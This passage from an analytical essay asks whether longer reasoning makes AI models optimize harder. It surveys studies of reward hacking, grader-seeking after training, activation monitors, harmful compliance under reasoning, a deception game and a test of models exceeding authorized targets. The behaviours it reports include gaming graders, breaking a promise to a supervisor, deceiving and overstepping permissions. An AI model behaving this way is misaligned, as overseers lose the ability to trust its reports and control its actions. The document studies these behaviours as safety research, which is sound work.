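These results show that models game more after training, but they don't show that the models learned to seek a high score. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, tested this more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents about what its grader (the system that scores its work) rewards.

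For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while the developer preferred ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers then measured how often each copy used list comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the developer prefers them

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer's preference has a negative gap. Contrasting the two preferences is useful because a model given only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

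Højmark and colleagues applied this method to successive versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed close to zero. As expected, a version of gpt-oss-120b that another organization had trained to exploit rewards had a larger average gap than the original model, at 86 points compared with 33.

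The same tendency appeared in a test of honesty, in which the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept this promise much more in the later version of o3 than in the early version.

This gives independent reason to think that training pushed a model toward a particular proxy, which most of the evidence on inverse scaling lacks. But it compares stages of training, and a model could become more sensitive to its grader during training even if longer reasoning made no difference. Running the same pair of copies at low and high effort would test whether reasoning length also matters. If the grader gap grew with effort, that would be strong evidence that longer reasoning makes a model pursue the reward harder.

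*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a briefing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that more capable models exploit flawed measures in more sophisticated ways. But a more capable model has usually had different training as well as more computation, so comparing it with a less capable one doesn't show what happens when the same model thinks for longer.

### Signs of reward hacking inside a model

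An experiment on small models suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on what a model has already learned. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary instructions and examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed score. The reward-hacking examples made up from 0% to 100% of the mixture.

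The researchers then built a monitor that reads a model's internal activity as the model writes each token. They trained the monitor to distinguish the models trained without reward-hacking examples from those trained only on such examples. For any other model, the monitor estimates which group's activity is more similar.

In the Llama and Falcon models that had seen 5% or 10% reward-hacking examples, the signal was stronger when the model reasoned before answering than when it answered directly. In the Qwen model, this difference was smaller or reversed. Reasoning raised the signal little in models that had seen 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples, probably because it was already high. In models that had seen none, the signal stayed low at every reasoning length.

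If longer reasoning strengthens optimization, the results should look roughly like this. Reasoning can't make a model better at pursuing an objective it never acquired, so the amplification should appear only after some training toward that objective. However, drift could also produce this pattern if partly trained models fall into a familiar style as they write. The monitor measures how closely a model's activity resembles that of a reward-hacking model, so it doesn't show that the answer earns a higher score.

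The comparison also mixes two kinds of text, which may account for some of the difference. The monitor averaged its estimates over the reasoning when a model reasoned, but over the answer when it answered directly. The reasoning traces were short, with a target of 64 to 512 tokens. The signal declined over the course of Llama's traces but rose toward the end of Qwen's. Wilhelm and colleagues describe their evidence on reasoning as correlational.

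### Compliance with harmful requests

Reasoning can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave four Qwen3 models harmful requests with reasoning turned on and off. Another model rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. They also tested the models on mathematics problems.

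| Model | Harmful responses, reasoning off | Harmful responses, reasoning on | Math accuracy, reasoning off | Math accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% | 8.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 15.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% | 11.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 42.1% |

One explanation is that reasoning makes a model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. The reasoning traces give this some support, since they often dealt with one part of the request, such as producing a detailed tutorial, without addressing the danger. If so, reasoning would be optimizing more strongly for a proxy, in this case obedience to the user. But the last model in the table gave harmful responses nearly twice as often while its mathematics score hardly changed. It seems to have become more compliant without getting better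 at solving problems in general, although mathematics is only an indirect measure of how well a model follows instructions.

Yan and colleagues attribute the increase partly to careless reasoning habits, such as looking for quick confirmation of a first answer, relying on familiar choices and settling for partial compliance with the instructions. When they started a model's reasoning with a sentence committing it to one of these habits, harmful responses rose by about 10% on average across eight models.

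They tested length separately by training the same eight models on two sets of mathematics solutions of similar length, only one of which contained the careless habits. After training on the careless solutions, all eight models gave harmful responses more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. After training on the other set, the rate of harmful responses fell for five models but rose by 29 points for Mixtral. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter more than its length, at least when models learn from it.

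The researchers also examined the internals of Qwen3-4B. With reasoning turned off, the prompt contains an empty space where the reasoning would normally go. Certain attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on, focused on this space when the model responded to harmful requests. Disabling those heads weakened the internal signal associated with refusal more than disabling random ones did, so the model's tendency to refuse may depend partly on having no reasoning to read. This fits drift better than stronger optimization, because the reasoning would interfere with a learned refusal without helping the model meet any objective.

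Like the Claude comparison between no reasoning and high effort, these results compare reasoning with no reasoning. They don't show that harmful responses would keep increasing as the traces got longer.

### When more reasoning makes a model less effective at harm

*Lies We Can See* (2026) tested AI agents in a game of deception, in which an imposter tries to kill the crewmates without witnesses while the crewmates try to complete their missions. As the imposter, GPT-5 mini won 58% of matches at the original effort setting but 21% (5 of 24) at high effort. If extra thinking generally made a model pursue its objective harder, a model given this openly harmful role should have won more often at high effort.

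The agent's plans at high effort explain much of the change. It repeatedly postponed an attack to wait for a moment when nobody was watching, which gave the crewmates time to progress on their missions. The agent became much worse at winning, the objective set by the game, though one could say it became better at a different objective, avoiding witnesses. The same shift toward caution appeared repeatedly, so it is better described as drift than as noise.

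The result comes from an exploratory test of one model, and the researchers don't present it as a general effect of reasoning. It still matters for safety testing, because evaluators who used only the highest effort setting, assuming that a model is most dangerous when it thinks longest, would have found this agent far less effective at deception than it was at the original setting.

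## What the findings mean for arguments about maximizing AI

According to the maximization argument, a system that optimizes an imperfect objective harder produces worse outcomes. Applied to longer reasoning, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system ranks its options by an objective that differs from what people want.
2. Longer thinking lets the system search through more options.
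3. Searching harder for the top of a mismatched ranking leads to worse outcomes.
4. Longer thinking therefore makes the system more dangerous.

The better-known version of the argument concerns capability rather than thinking time. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher who doubts it, sketches it in four steps. First, developers build AI as intelligent as the smartest people. Second, they build AI far more intelligent than any person or institution. Third, that AI is extremely effective at reaching whatever goal it has. Fourth, if its goal differs even slightly from human values, the result is disastrous, because seizing power is a useful step in many plans. Hägele and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for the same concern. Inverse scaling could refute the version about thinking time without refuting this one, since a future model might be far more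 capable at every reasoning length.

### Effort and optimization power

Long before reasoning models existed, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how strongly a process optimizes. It requires a ranking of all the possible outcomes by how much the process prefers them:

optimization power = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

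The result is in bits. Each AIME problem has one correct answer among 1,000 possible whole numbers, so finding it takes about 10 bits.

Optimization power depends only on the result of a search. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguishes it from effort, which depends on how the search works and the resources each step uses. Reasoning tokens measure effort, so even if longer thinking means more search, that matters only if the extra effort produces more optimization power.

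Longer reasoning doesn't always produce more optimization. For example, Claude Opus 4's answer to the question about counting two games went from 2, which is correct, to 26 with long reasoning. If the possible answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 99, ranked by how close they are to the right answer, answering 2 takes 6.6 bits of optimization. Answering 26 takes only 1.9 bits, because 27 of the 100 numbers are at least that close.

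### When harder search does harm

The premise that harder search makes outcomes worse rests on Goodhart's law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe cases in which people rely on a metric so heavily that further optimization is "ineffective or harmful". The maximization argument holds only if further optimization is harmful, because extra effort that achieved nothing would be wasteful but wouldn't make a system more dangerous.

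*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms of Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy matches the goal only partly. For example, choosing basketball players by height alone misses some good players but is still better than choosing at random. In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to unusual cases where the proxy is no longer correlated with the goal. This is harder to anticipate because the problem doesn't appear in typical outputs.

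In causal Goodhart, raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. For example, Gao and colleagues suggest that informative answers may be both longer and better, in which case padding an answer won't improve it. In adversarial Goodhart, the system manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their law of over-optimization might break down once models were capable of it.

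Whether harder search does harm also depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal, meaning how likely very large discrepancies are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a similar classification without assuming that the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

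For example, suppose a program scores answers accurately, except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a bug and gets the top score whatever its quality. A system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With 10 candidates, the chosen answer is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and with 100 it is 2.3 better. With 1,000 candidates the advantage falls to 1.2, because often at least one of them triggers the bug. With 10,000 this almost always happens, and the chosen answer is no better than one picked at random. If the answers that trigger the bug are worse than average, the chosen answer is worse than a random one.

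The bug matters more as the search gets wider, but only if the system really searches by that score. The findings on longer reasoning bear on different parts of the argument:

| Finding | Premise it bears on | Effect on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 counts two games less accurately with a larger budget | Longer thinking means more search | Weakens it, since no named objective is better served |
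| Longer traces for the same question vary more between runs | The system ranks options by an objective | Weakens it for these errors, since the runs don't favour one wrong answer |
| Claude Opus 5.5 measures materials much better at higher effort | Longer thinking means more search | Supports it, for an objective that people wanted |
| o3 follows its grader's supposed preferences more as training continues | The objective differs from what people want | Supports it, but not through longer thinking |
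| Answers chosen by a reward model get worse with too many candidates | Harder search leads to worse outcomes | Supports it for explicit selection, not for a single trace |
| Six models game specifications more at high effort, on average | All three | Supports them where the score was flawed |

People who accept all these findings can still disagree about what they imply for more capable systems.

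### Does a wrong answer show that thinking isn't maximization?

One response is that falling accuracy refutes the idea that thinking is maximization. If thinking longer meant optimizing harder, then a model that loses the right answer by thinking longer should be serving some objective better. It is hard to see what that objective could be when a model concludes that a board game and a video game make 26 games.

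One can always invent a goal afterwards that fits a model's answer, such as producing an even number that uses the 13% in the question. Yudkowsky discusses the same problem with 30 coin flips, since some mind could have wanted any random-looking sequence. He proposes calling something an optimizer only if describing its preferences and power shortens the whole description of its behaviour, and no simpler description does as well. If a coin always lands heads, adding a preference for heads doesn't shorten the description.

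The counting errors don't meet this standard. We can describe them without mentioning a goal, by saying that the model uses numbers that look relevant. Yudkowsky adds that the idea of an optimizer is most useful when we can disturb a system and still predict where it will end up. When Gema and colleagues replaced the mathematical distractors with philosophical ones, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, whereas a system aiming at a wrong total would have found another way to reach it.

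The best reply is that a system can have an aim and still fail to reach it. A chess player who blunders because she thought too long was still trying to win. On most hard problems, longer reasoning also makes models more likely to find a correct answer among many wrong ones, as it did on the AIME.

Specification gaming is a more direct counterexample, because high effort led more runs to satisfy a flawed score that the researchers had named in advance. So inverse scaling shows only that longer thinking isn't always stronger optimization, which makes the number of reasoning tokens a poor guide to how hard a model is optimizing.

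### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein, who later helped write *The Hot Mess of AI*, accepts that AI may be misaligned. The usual argument for catastrophe also assumes supercoherence, his term for behaviour much more coherent than that of any person or human institution. His hot mess theory is that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, so he thinks harm resembling industrial accidents or misinformation is more likely than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

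His evidence was the survey of animals, people, organizations and AI models that *The Hot Mess of AI* later cited. He had 11 acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both do the ranking, without telling them his hypothesis. Within each category, those judged more intelligent were generally judged less coherent. AI models also seemed far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

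The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question asked both how well an entity seems to pursue a single fixed objective and how far it avoids undermining itself. A large company with many aims would rank low on the first measure even if its departments worked well together. Sohl-Dickstein adds that people may mistake plans they don't understand for incoherence. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but more of its actions would puzzle us. He describes the survey as a pilot whose results are suggestive.

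Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system because each new token changes the state that produces the next one. Only a tiny share of all possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective, so developers have to train a model to do so. This is true but weak evidence by itself, because systems that write grammatical English are also very rare, and training produces them reliably. Developers are now putting great effort into models that can complete long tasks, which requires at least some consistency.

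Even if the theory is right, a less coherent system can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein lists this among the ways his own conclusion could mislead, and gives a rough formula:

effective capability = total capability × share of it applied coherently

Suppose one system has a capability of 100 and applies half of it coherently, and another has a capability of 1,000 and applies a fifth of it coherently. The second is more of a hot mess, but its effective capability is 200, compared with 50 for the first. Each time capability doubles, the coherent share would have to fall by more than half for effective capability to decline. The survey can't show whether it falls that fast, because it only ranked entities. He suggests measuring effective capability directly.

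The strongest objection is that a system doesn't have to be very coherent to be dangerous. In a LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a critic restates the argument with the premise that an agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently, and calls this version obviously wrong. Humans are a good counterexample to the premise, since they have harmed other species even though Sohl-Dickstein himself describes people as hot messes.

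The restatement is a little unfair, because he claims only that incoherent AI's failures will be less catastrophic and less surprising, not that it is harmless. A subtly misaligned but coherent AI might cooperate until its goal conflicted with people's interests, whereas he thinks incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development. Common failures are likely to be obvious throughout development, but rare ones are much less likely to be.

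### Why noise can still be dangerous

Noise can make severe actions much more common without changing the average action. Suppose an agent's actions follow a bell curve around a harmless average, and an action does serious damage only if it falls at least four standard deviations to one side. About one action in 32,000 falls that far. If longer reasoning doubles the spread, the same threshold is only two standard deviations from the average, and about one action in 44 crosses it.

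Testing may not reveal such actions while they are still rare. If an agent does something severe in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing it. A company that then runs the agent a million times should expect about 100 such runs.

Damage in the world often can't be averaged away as wrong answers on a test can. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They point out that variation usually accumulates over a long series of actions unless something corrects it.

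Noise offers some protection against a long harmful plan. If the plan needs 100 steps and the agent has a 2% chance of departing from it at each one, the agent completes the plan only 13% of the time. But developers have good reasons to remove this noise, because it also ruins useful plans. If the agent samples three independent proposals for each step and follows the majority, its chance of departing from the plan falls to about 0.12% per step, and it completes the plan 89% of the time. Because the vote happens before the agent acts, this method works even when actions can't be undone, but it can't help with steps whose consequences nobody can judge beforehand.

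Voting can also turn an occasional tendency into a consistent one. Suppose a model chooses a harmful plan in 30% of its runs and each of ten harmless plans in 7%. The harmful plan is the most common choice, so a vote among 100 independent runs would select it almost every time. If the most common plan were harmless, the same vote would make the system safer.

Selecting the highest-scoring candidate turns random variation into higher scores. The best of 100 candidates is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the spread of the scores doubles the gain from selection. If the score is flawed, a wider spread gives the system more room to over-optimize it, even though no single run was optimizing for it.

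Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an organization's rules may direct many people toward a more coherent goal than any of them could pursue alone, and that a framework coordinating many AI models might do the same. He also suggests that sufficiently intelligent systems might use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent. If intelligence and coherence began to rise together, he would take that as a warning sign.

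Larger reasoning budgets have already produced a slight change of this kind. They raised accuracy on GPQA and made most models' errors a little more consistent. This is hardly alarming on a science test, where a model that answers consistently is usually right.

### What long tasks show about goals

Another response is that errors on test questions reveal little about a model's goals. Someone who miscounts the items in a shopping basket may still plan a career competently. Hägele and colleagues partly concede this. They could measure bias only against a known target, such as a correct answer or a passing test, so their method can't detect a hidden goal.

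Long tasks are better evidence that a system can pursue an aim, because the work has to serve the same result for hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, updated its estimates in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports on them in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to the title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

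An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a human 40 hours can't be straying from its task very often. If its risk of failure is constant, that risk is about 1.7% per hour of human work. The agent couldn't succeed this often if it drifted steadily or accumulated noise at the rates seen in some forced traces, unless it also corrected most of its mistakes.

But this trend compares successive models, which differ in training as well as in how long they work. Tests of one model at different effort settings are more relevant to the argument about thinking time. In the physics experiments by Weston and colleagues, for example, extra computation clearly served an aim.

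The strongest reply to the evidence from long tasks is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is much messier. He finds, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's models could handle in the company's own work at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

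This weakens forecasts based on the benchmark more than it weakens the basic point. An agent that can reliably do a few hours of messy research is still working toward a goal. The bigger problem for the maximization argument is that the user supplies the goal in these tasks. Success shows that a model can search for ways to reach a goal, but not that it has a goal of its own or that its goal differs from what people want.

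Success rates also don't show how an agent fails. An agent that fails half of its week-long tasks might repeat one mistake or make a different one each time. Longer time horizons are therefore compatible with the hot mess theory.

### Does thinking amplify what training instilled?

The remaining position is that the danger comes from the training objective. On this view, longer thinking amplifies whatever training instilled, so it makes a well-trained model more useful and a badly trained one more harmful. The experiments on specification gaming fit this fairly well, since models gamed more after reinforcement learning and, on average, at high reasoning effort.

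Hägele and colleagues found much variation in the errors of current models, but they still worry that if developers specify the training objective poorly, the gap between that objective and the intended one would account for most of the error as models become more capable.

A model's errors could become less consistent for a while before this happens. In the following example, with invented numbers, bias is the sum of the first two columns, and error is bias² plus variance:

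| Model | Departure from the training objective | Gap between training and intended objective | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Stronger | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 67% |
| Nearly perfect at its training objective | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 17% |

The third model fails rarely by this measure, but most of its remaining error comes from consistently pursuing the wrong objective. Someone who had seen only the first two models might have concluded that more capable models fail more randomly. The example keeps the gap between the two objectives fixed at 0.1. If extremal Goodhart applies, a stronger model might also reach unusual situations where the objectives differ more, and total error could rise again.

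Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified training goals becomes relatively more important if capable AI is more likely to be a hot mess than to invent and pursue a goal of its own. This differs from the popular reading of their paper. They say it remains a problem when AI pursues poorly chosen goals that developers did train for.

A comparison between two OpenAI models somewhat supports the view that training matters more than capability. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while the more capable Astra never did. If greater capability always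 made a model pursue a task by any means, Astra should have gone beyond its target more often than Sol.

However, this is the developer's own claim about a single test, and a rate of zero there doesn't mean the model stays within its limits elsewhere. The two models also differ in much more than the training meant to prevent this behaviour. The announcement only compares one model with the other, so it doesn't show what happens when either one thinks for longer.

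The most serious objection to the amplification view is that it can explain almost any result. A proponent can attribute more cheating at high effort to a trained desire for high scores, and less cheating to trained caution. Yudkowsky's standard applies here too. A preference inferred from some of the evidence has to predict enough of the remaining evidence to make up for what was used to infer it.

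Some findings are also hard to describe as amplification. Developers don't train models to miscount games. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, longer reasoning made honest advice more common, apparently because deceptive recommendations were less stable. In the sales setting, Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales at high effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. To explain that difference as amplification, one would have to identify, before comparing the two effort settings, what training had instilled in each model.
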